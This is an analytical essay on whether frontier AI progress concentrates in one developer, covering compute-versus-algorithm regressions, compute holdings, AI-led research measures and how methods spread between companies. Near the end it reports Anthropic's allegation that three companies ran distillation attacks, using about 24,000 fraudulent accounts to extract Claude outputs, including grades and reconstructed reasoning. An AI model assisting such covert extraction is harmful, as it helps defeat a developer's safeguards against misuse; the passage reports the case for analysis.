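β itself is uncertain at the top. Among the smaller half of the major developers' models, ten times more compute adds 1.10 to the log-odds, but among the larger half it adds only 0.47. If we use 0.47 for the frontier, even a 5,000-fold rise in compute adds just 1.7, about two thirds of the total. The 160- to 720-fold rise adds between 1.0 and 1.3, or 40% to 52%. In the same half of the sample, shared progress adds 0.80, equivalent to 50 times more compute rather than 7.5. With only 61 models these estimates are imprecise too, but the share of 80% to 90% clearly depends on assuming that compute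 is worth as much to a giant model as to a small one.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the third-party estimates, which makes DeepSeek V3 the best model of the last period. They again found compute to be the main contributor, accounting for 1.5 of a log-odds rise that works out at 1.8. (Their table gives the total as 2.5, which is the figure for GPT-4.5.) But they put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 operations, which is the result of applying the usual formula to all 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. According to DeepSeek, V3 uses only 37 billion of those parameters for any one token. Counting only these gives 10^24.5 operations and reduces compute's contribution to about 0.5 of the 1.8. The correction would also make V3 look far more efficient, so the study's low estimate of 2.3 for DeepSeek may be partly due to how it counted parameters.

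Compute was probably still the largest single contributor to frontier scores in this period if GPT-4.5 is the endpoint. The comparison with DeepSeek V3 suggests that a developer could come within about 11 percentage points of GPT-4.5 mostly through means other than compute.

### Compute belongs to someone

Even if the compute share really were 90%, that would not show that progress is shared, because particular companies buy the compute. Suppose firm A in the one-leader history gained its 20 points by buying chips that its rivals couldn't afford. A regression would attribute all of the gain to compute and none to company methods, even though one company made all the progress. If all four firms had bought the chips, the regression would give the same β and the same compute share.

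The decomposition sorts gains by type, and each type can be concentrated in one actor or spread across many. To find out which, an analyst needs to know who can buy or rent the computing power. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute. Their conclusion still allows for one firm or country to pull far ahead if it secures such access.

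Private methods can also improve a company's models indirectly, by helping it pay for more compute. A company might find a way to double its efficiency, win customers with the better model and spend the revenue on ten times more compute. The doubling would add 0.24 to its log-odds and the compute would add 0.79. The regression would attribute about three quarters of the gain to compute, even though none of the gain would have happened without the private discovery.

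### How a company's choices distort the estimate

Companies also decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows how this distorts a regression. He examined a 2024 study, also led by Anson Ho, which assumed that methods improve steadily over time and that all developers' methods are equally good at any given time. Whitfill points out that this assumption rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in the same year.

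If developers with better hidden methods also use more data, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their methods to data, and its estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. The estimate is too high if better methods let a developer use less data, perhaps because it is already ahead. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and data was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

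Whitfill also compared the 2024 study with controlled experiments that varied the data while keeping the methods fixed. The experiments gave a return to data of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the study's regression. If selection explained the entire difference, the study would have overstated algorithmic progress about ninefold, though he says the two estimates could differ for many other reasons.

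The developer constants that Mertens and colleagues add remove part of this problem, because a company that is always twice as efficient as its rivals no longer distorts β. The constants can't correct for a company that gives its largest budgets to whichever designs did best in testing, because compute is then correlated with ε. They also can't correct for differences among the hundreds of models that share a constant for "small developers". Whitfill's preferred solution is an experiment that assigns compute or algorithms at random. A company could do this internally at small scale, but nobody is likely to do it with models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

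### Advantages that grow and inventions that spread

A constant also can't represent a growing lead, which the single-leader argument predicts. Suppose a company is no more efficient than its rivals in the first period, 4 times as efficient in the second and 16 times in the third. If it releases the same number of models in each period, its constant will show a steady fourfold advantage. Its early models will do worse than the regression predicts and its late ones better, and these differences will be treated as random error. If the company's compute also grew along with its advantage, the estimated effect of compute would include some of the gain from its private methods.

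Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that ε includes changes of this kind and that they had too few models to estimate a separate constant for each company in each period. Some statistical methods let a company's advantage drift over time, but they also need more data than most leading companies have produced. So a finding that developer constants matter little at the frontier is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because it averages over about two and a half years in which AI did little of the research.

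The period constants have a different weakness. If one company invents a method early in 2023 and everyone has copied it by the end of the year, models from the second period onwards all score higher. The regression counts the gain as shared progress, which is a fair description of who benefits but not of who caused it. Each period lasts nine months to a year, longer than the typical lags between released models, so a method can stay private for several months and still be counted almost entirely in the shared term. Cheaper data or a general habit of training on test-like questions would raise the same constant without any copying.

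All of the 7.5-fold shared gain had arrived by the second period, since the constant is 0.70 in that period and 0.69 in the third. Shared progress may have stalled after that, or the mix of models may have changed. The size of the gain also depends on β, the amount that ten times more compute adds to the log-odds. If β were 0.60, one standard error below the estimate, the shared gain would be 14-fold.

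The 7.5-fold figure works out to about 3.5-fold a year if spread evenly. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the 2024 study that Whitfill criticised found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is equivalent to 2.7-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, based on a line drawn through the models that were most compute-efficient for their time.

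Part of the difference arises because MIRI's line combines shared progress with private advantages and one-off successes. The most efficient models tend to come from the most efficient developers when they do unusually well. In Mertens and colleagues' sample, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% needed 50 times less compute at the end than at the start. The first such model was Google's Flan UL2 and the last was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and the company constants contributed as much to the improvement as the shared gain did. When they included small developers, the compute needed fell nearly 8,000-fold.

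Some of a company's apparent private advantage may come from other companies' models. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, called its teacher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the compute. It also mentions Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on text written by other AI models. The compute figures for such small models leave out the compute used to train the models they learned from, so Microsoft's estimated 60-fold advantage could partly reflect other companies' compute. This error is the reverse of the one for copied inventions, because here a gain that passed between companies counts as one company's secret.

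### Shared methods that help the largest developers most

A method that everyone knows may not help everyone equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 2024 study's estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

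The researchers then trained models of several sizes to see whether the savings grew with scale. Most did not, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older network design it replaced, rose from 7.9-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to a typical large compute budget of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, adds another 3.7-fold gain at that budget. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct. The total gain was about 3,360-fold for the large budget but perhaps only 20-fold for a budget of 10¹⁶ operations.

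Both inventions were public, so any developer could use them. Suppose one developer has 100 times as much compute as another, and both adopt a published method that triples efficiency at the smaller scale and raises it thirtyfold at the larger. The leader's advantage in effective compute grows from 100-fold to 1,000-fold, even though both use the same method. Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that algorithmic progress has helped builders with large budgets more than those with small budgets. This counts against Hanson's expectation that competitors stay close together when innovations spread freely.

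The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimates for 2023 budgets extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude, and the relationship could change over that range. The experiments also left out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI suspects account for much of the progress that others have attributed to algorithms.

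These estimates also depend on the baseline. The paper considers a line of transformers that activate only some of their parameters at a time and whose training budgets grow every year. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. An analyst who uses the LSTM as the baseline could therefore report fast algorithmic progress in a year when nobody invented a new algorithm.

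Mertens and colleagues assume in their main equation that shared progress multiplies everyone's compute by the same amount. They tested this by letting β differ between periods. Ten times more compute added 0.64 to the log-odds in the first period and 0.80 in the last, but the difference was well within the margin of error, so the test can't rule out either no change or a real increase of that size. Such an increase would matter, because it would add 0.48 to the log-odds lead of a developer with 1,000 times as much compute as its rival. Ho and colleagues couldn't settle the question with their index either, because they had too few suitable models spanning several orders of magnitude of compute.

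The two sets of results are compatible because the largest scale-dependent change, the move to the transformer, happened before the regression's sample began in October 2022. Gundlach and colleagues also found that early and modern transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate.

### Reasoning models

The study's sample ended just as the way to reach the frontier was changing. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in December 2024, and GPT-4.5, the study's best model, never held that record. Epoch AI analyst Josh You says in *Transformer*'s *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

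Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data don't cover the compute these models use while answering. Adding them barely changed the Shapley shares but made progress at the frontier less dependent on training compute, though compute remained the largest contributor. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning had the same effect as a tenfold increase in initial training compute. Using Mertens and colleagues' β, that effect equals 0.79 in log-odds, more than all the shared progress in their sample.

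No replication appears to both cover reasoning models properly and separate developers. MIRI's estimate includes later training stages, such as training for reasoning, but doesn't divide the gains among companies. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models of different sizes from one DeepSeek family and finds no strong evidence that the larger ones reason more efficiently. It leaves the sources of capability and efficiency gains to future work. The main obstacle is that companies publish little about the compute they use for later training stages or for answering questions.

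The missing data could distort estimates for models such as GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. But OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and some of that paid for experiments. A regression on final training runs would attribute GPT-5's improvement entirely to better methods, even though OpenAI may have found them through experiments that a poorer rival couldn't afford.

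## What company resources and internal reports show

To judge whether a rival with fewer resources could have run OpenAI's experiments, an analyst needs to know how much computing power each developer has and how much of it goes to research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing power that five American developers used in December 2025 for research, training and *inference* (running finished models). It measures this in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the peak computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

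| Developer | Thousand H100e in use | 90% interval | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615 | 551–700 | The company itself |

OpenAI may have had slightly more computing power than Google DeepMind, but the uncertainty ranges overlap too much to be sure. OpenAI is the only one of the five companies that has disclosed its capacity over time, which it measured in electrical power. Its capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts into a 17-fold rise in computing power. In an internal memo, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, or about 70% of its own. But Anthropic's reported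 cloud bill for the year was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's.

These differences in computing power don't predict the differences in capability very well. If training budgets were proportional to total computing power, OpenAI's 2.8-fold advantage over xAI would put xAI about seven points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which matches the actual gap in June 2026. But the same calculation puts Google within a point of OpenAI, and Google was six points behind.

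The table also can't support a comparison between countries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that the project has started with the largest American developers and hasn't yet covered the leading Chinese ones.

### Owners, tenants and research budgets

Ownership of AI computing capacity has become more concentrated. The five largest owners held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But much of this capacity isn't available to the owners' AI laboratories. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly three times what DeepMind used. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google has said that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. Meta uses a large share of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements.

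Some developers rent chips from their direct competitors. Google supplies chips to Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Hanson listed trade in inputs between firms as one of the things that should keep a leader's advantage small. But an owner that expected AI to become far more valuable might keep its chips for itself when a contract ended.

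Companies that rent AI chips can still come to dominate their use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. If their combined share started at 20% and their computing power quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their computing power could hardly grow faster than the chip industry.

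The companies may rank differently by how much compute they use for research and development (R&D). In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for R&D and half for inference, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. If the even split held in December, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100e for R&D. Anthropic would have matched that by using 73% of its capacity for R&D, and Google DeepMind by using 55%. Epoch AI gives no split for either company, so we don't know which of the three had the most compute for R&D.

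Most spending figures also combine research and customer use. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic was reportedly on course to increase its quarterly spending from about $3 billion to $6 billion in the first half of 2026. The higher figure is roughly half of OpenAI's planned quarterly average for that year. Customers' use of Claude could account for much of Anthropic's increase, so the increase doesn't show how fast its research budget grew.

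Staff numbers are even harder to compare. Cunningham and colleagues list how R&D spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI models for research as one of the biggest gaps in the public evidence. Anthropic reported in its amended filing for a stock-market listing that its headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

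That growth included many people outside research. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic study, published on 16 October, in which technical teams' share of staff fell from 61% to 56% over a year. Technical teams still grew, but sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. The share of junior employees within technical teams also fell, from 21% to 14%, so a count of technical staff would miss this change in experience.

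### How the picture has changed since 2023

Three years earlier, researchers could learn more from what companies published. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared companies by their publications and citations, their largest training runs, and how often other developers adopted their inventions. The publication data covered 66,175 works from 2010 to mid-2023.

The leading company depended on the measure. Google and Microsoft had the most publications and citations in total, but OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind had more citations per publication. The study counted DeepMind separately from the rest of Google because the two merged only in 2023. Google's laboratories had the largest training runs for much of the 2010s, but OpenAI had since taken the lead. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times as many as Google's PaLM 2 and five times as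 many as Anthropic's Claude 2.

Anthropic was too new for the publication measures, but by June 2026 it was almost level with OpenAI on the ECI. Microsoft ranked near the top for publications, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes the internal laboratories at Google and Meta as much more advanced than Microsoft's. An analyst who relied on publication counts in 2023 would have missed Anthropic, one of today's two leaders, and overrated Microsoft, whose main contribution has been to supply computing power to others.

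The study also found that companies such as Tencent, Baidu and Huawei had fewer citations per author than their American competitors. Cottier and colleagues warned that many Chinese companies' activities didn't appear in the academic literature they searched. Tencent, for example, had more AI patents than Google or Microsoft. By mid-2026 the best Chinese model was only about seven months behind the frontier, so weak citation records were a poor guide to how close to the frontier a Chinese company could get.

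The largest computing budgets have grown too. According to Epoch AI, a developer with a million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. By the median estimates, three of the five developers in the December table had that much, and Meta was just short of it.

### An index of concentration

Economists often summarize market shares with one number, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Four equal shares give 4 × 625 = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Squaring makes large firms count for more, so the index rises when a big firm takes business from a small one.

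If the five developers in the December table were the whole market, their shares would be about 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%, and the index would be about 2,220. Five equal firms would give 2,000, so these five were fairly close to equal. If Google DeepMind's true figure were at the top of its interval, the index would rise to about 2,450.

The choice of market makes a much bigger difference. Epoch AI's reference estimate is 16 million H100e operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The same five developers would be using the same chips, but the index for the whole world would be only about 330 if all the other users were tiny. The wider market is relevant if chips now used to recommend videos could be switched to frontier research. Otherwise, the narrower one is.

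The index doesn't measure whether firms share their methods, because it is calculated only from each firm's percentage of total effort. Four laboratories with equal effort score 2,500 whether they publish everything or keep every discovery secret, even though the frontier in the earlier four-laboratory example moved four times as fast with full sharing as with none.

The index also doesn't depend on which company holds which share. It is 3,000 whether one company holds the 40% share for four years or a different company holds it each year. Trade between competitors can even raise it. If we move Colossus 1 from xAI to Anthropic in the December figures, the index for use rises from about 2,220 to 2,360, while an index for ownership doesn't change. Neither index measures whether either company's engineers learned anything from the other's.

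### Research led by AI

Companies have begun to publish measures of how much AI contributes to their own research. These measures matter because of Yudkowsky's argument about recursivity. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, on a measure Anthropic calls the R&D Automation Index.

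It uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

The scale came from Epoch AI, whose researchers divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems could automate each one. They described the result as a first attempt. Anthropic then rated its own work from Slack messages and other internal records, and said in its September 2026 post on the index that it used its own AI models to do so.

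The rise from under 1% to 26% partly reflects where the line between levels falls, since a modest improvement can produce a large jump in the index. If Claude went from completing 45% of a typical task to 55%, a rater who took "most" to mean more than half would move the whole task from AL3 to AL4.

It also doesn't measure speed. If the work that Claude led took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, because people have to check its work. iXBT reports that in some teams, reading all the output from interactive Claude sessions could take more than half the working week.

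OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, as a system that could set its own research questions.

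OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools) had succeeded at tasks researchers set. The agents generally succeeded more often between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a person intervened at least once. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced.

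The two companies' disclosures are hard to put side by side:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Claude leads 26% of AI R&D (August 2026) | Automated research intern (September 2026) |
| What qualifies | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt, with a person supervising | Well-defined tasks, some of several days, under human direction |
| Who judged | Anthropic, with its own AI models | OpenAI |
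| Agents' working time | Six times that of the staff operating them, counting only interactive agents | 3.1 times that of all staff in the research organisation |
| Agents first outworked staff | March 2026 | June 2026 or later |

The figures in the last two rows were calculated differently, so they don't show that Anthropic was about three months ahead or used AI twice as intensively. Anthropic's sixfold figure compares interactive agents with the people who were running them, whereas OpenAI's includes researchers who used agents very little. An hour of agent time may also produce much more useful work at one company than at the other. The figures wouldn't reflect this, because an inefficient agent that spends all night on a failed experiment raises them as much as one that finds something useful.

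Anthropic's stock-market filing has the same problem on a larger scale, because its figures on internal AI use don't show that competitors' use grew any more slowly. In April 2026, the company's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, overtook its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. That use had grown more than 250-fold between January and September, when Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions. The company believes that this use of AI speeds up development, "further strengthening our leadership position", but it has good reason to say so in a filing meant to attract investors.

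### Outside checks on one company

Staff surveys are a weak way to measure how much AI speeds up research. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

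Anthropic has given lower estimates of how much AI speeds up its work than its employees have. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its staff had earlier reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity, and some put the speedup from the latest model as high as twelvefold in informal Slack polls in October.

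METR then worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October on a more direct estimate. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* describes the results. METR had access to training and compute information, the scores of unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Using Anthropic's index of benchmark results, it estimated that capability had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research.

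This is much better evidence of feedback than a count of agents or lines of code, because METR measured the results of the research, included models the public had not seen, and checked an obvious alternative explanation. Still, its overall judgement was a wider range of 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

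Even a perfect version of the study couldn't show whether Anthropic was pulling ahead of its competitors. Suppose Anthropic and a competitor start with the same ECI score and each gains 14 points a year. If only Anthropic's progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, after a year it leads by almost 13 points. If both companies speed up by that much, neither leads. METR would find the same speedup at Anthropic in both cases, so it would need a matching estimate from the competitor to tell them apart.

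### Models that outsiders can't use

Companies also hold back some of the models they build, or limit who can use them. Anthropic, for example, first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. According to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, the two models that followed it were Claude Fable 5, which has safety classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's outputs, and Claude Mythos 5, which doesn't have them. A tester who had only Fable 5 could therefore underestimate what Anthropic's staff could do with Mythos 5 on tasks that the classifiers block.

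OpenAI was running experiments with models of the Astra class by late July 2026. On 7 August, the company confined Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. For at least six weeks, then, a table of released models left out a system that OpenAI already had. But OpenAI's researchers couldn't use Astra freely for all of that time, so a company may have a model before that model can speed up much of its research.

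Delays like these can distort a lag in either direction:

apparent lag = true lag + follower's release delay − leader's release delay

Suppose a follower reaches each level of capability three months after the leader. If the leader waits six months before releasing a model and the follower waits one, the follower's model comes out two months earlier, so the follower appears to be ahead. If the leader waits one month and the follower waits four, the apparent lag is six months, twice the true lag. When both wait equally long, the release dates show the true lag, although both reached the capability earlier than the public record suggests.

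A six-week release delay matters most when comparing the leading developers. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were 0.3 ECI points apart, about a week of average progress, so either could have been ahead internally. The best Chinese developer could have been level with them only if it had an unreleased model far better than anything it had released, and the two American companies had almost no unreleased progress.

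To correct the lags properly, an analyst would need to know when each company first reached a given level internally, measured with the same tests. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. Evaluators with such access at several companies could make the comparison, but they might have trouble publishing it. Anthropic censored METR's report on the grounds that the confidential details could help other AI developers.

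## How methods pass from one developer to another

AI developers can learn from each other through confidential reports and other sources, and what they learn depends on the source. A developer may acquire a *method*, which its engineers can apply and improve. It may acquire a *capability*, a working skill in an AI model, even if nobody at the company knows how to create that skill from scratch. Or it may learn only a *direction*, a line of research worth pursuing. A company with the leader's methods could overtake the leader, but a company that only copies capabilities has to wait for the leader to produce the next one.

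### Seven channels

Developers learn methods from published papers. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and all the leading language-model developers went on to use it. Companies now reveal much less about how they train their best models. DeepSeek was an exception when it described the training of its reasoning model R1 in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand". Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, and that DeepSeek added details about its training data in response to reviewers' comments.

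Released weights pass on a capability immediately. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it or train it further without knowing how to build one. The files show the network's design, but not the training data or the failed experiments.

People who change jobs take methods with them, including ones nobody has written down. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by June 2026 the two companies were almost level. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 2025 for its new Superintelligence Labs, which released Muse Spark the following April. But Anthropic and Meta also spent heavily on computing power, so these cases don't show how much of their progress came from what their founders and new hires already knew.

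Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, mainly passes on capabilities. DeepSeek compared it with passing on a method, starting each time from the same 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model. The model solved 47% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition after DeepSeek applied R1's main training method to it, and 73% after DeepSeek trained it on answers generated with R1's help. A developer with a small model would therefore have gained more from distillation than from knowing the method, but only because R1 already existed.

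Shared suppliers often help many developers without any of them learning from another. Better Nvidia chips benefit all of Nvidia's customers, so they are a common cause of progress rather than a case of diffusion. But a supplier that works closely with several developers could pass methods or directions from one to another. Scale AI, for example, prepared training data for several companies. After Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, Google reportedly planned to stop using Scale. This suggests Google was worried about leaks, but it doesn't show that any had occurred.

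Theft can transfer anything a company stores, including its methods. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Leaked or stolen weights transfer a model's capabilities rather than the methods used to build it. The weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared on the open internet in March 2023, about a week after Meta offered the model to approved researchers, and hobbyists soon began adapting it.

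Developers can also learn from a competitor's success alone, which MIRI describes as a proof-of-concept effect. Once one company achieves a result, the others know it is possible. They learn only which direction to pursue, but they no longer risk spending money on something that can't be done.

### Reasoning models after o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It had taught the model to reason at length through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think. But it didn't explain how the rewards worked, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Competitors therefore learned the general approach and had good evidence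 that it would work, but they learned very little about how to carry it out.

Other developers' first comparable models soon followed:

| Date | Model | Days after o1-preview | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 69 | Visible reasoning, but no weights or paper |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 | Weights, but little about training |
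| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 | Visible reasoning, but little about training |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | Weights and a paper on the method |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | 130 | A paper on the method, but no weights |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 | Visible reasoning, but little about training |

The dates alone can't show whether these companies were reacting to OpenAI. DeepSeek later reported that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, took 198 hours on 512 chips, so a company with a strong base model could have started after OpenAI's announcement and still had a reasoning model within 69 days. It could also have started months earlier. By July 2024, journalists had reported that OpenAI was working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry, so competitors may have known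 about this work before September.

DeepSeek had an important part of the method before o1-preview came out. In February 2024, it published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation. GRPO generates several answers to a question and favours those that score above the group's average. DeepSeek first used it to improve a mathematics model, and later to train R1. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed: rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and searching through possible answers as game-playing programs do. A company that already had OpenAI's method would have had less reason to try these. Moonshot published a similarly simple method on the same day as R1, too soon to have learned it from the R1 paper.

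There is also some evidence of copying. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although it had trained the base model on web pages that included text written by those models. Each claim served the company making it. But OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so copying it directly would have been difficult. Most likely, OpenAI provided or confirmed the direction, published research provided many of the ingredients, and DeepSeek worked out much of the method itself. Google and Anthropic disclosed too little to support a similar judgment about them.

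Copying became much easier once other developers let users see their models' reasoning. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington took an open Alibaba model and trained it on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model, s1, beat o1-preview on competition mathematics.

### Copied outputs in 2026

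The university researchers copied openly and on a small scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies secretly copied from its Claude models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
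| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, programming and computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and the grading of answers |

The DeepSeek campaign collected more from Claude than examples to imitate. Some requests asked Claude to grade answers, and DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in its own reinforcement learning. Others asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Both kinds of output would help DeepSeek use a method it already had, so distillation can support a company's own research as well as replace it.

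MiniMax's behaviour is the clearest sign of one company reacting to another. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Cheaper chips or a new public paper wouldn't explain such a specific response.

These are Anthropic's allegations about its competitors, and it also cites them to argue for export controls on chips. Even if every detail is right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying companies' models improved. The s1 researchers needed only 1,000 examples for a large improvement in mathematics, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have helped a great deal, while millions of repetitive ones might have added little. Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. To test that, an analyst would need to compare models trained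 with and without Claude's outputs, as DeepSeek did with R1's outputs.

### How fast old results get cheaper

When methods spread, through whatever channel, a latecomer should need fewer resources to match an old result. The highest prominent estimate, published by MIRI's Technical Governance Team in December 2025, is that the training compute needed falls 16-fold to 60-fold each year.

One analysis estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given score on Artificial Analysis's index has fallen, using a series of scores from 5 to 65. For each score, it drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. The median rate of decline is 16-fold a year, or a halving every 2.9 months. An average that gives more weight to the better-documented scores is 57-fold a year, or a halving every two months.

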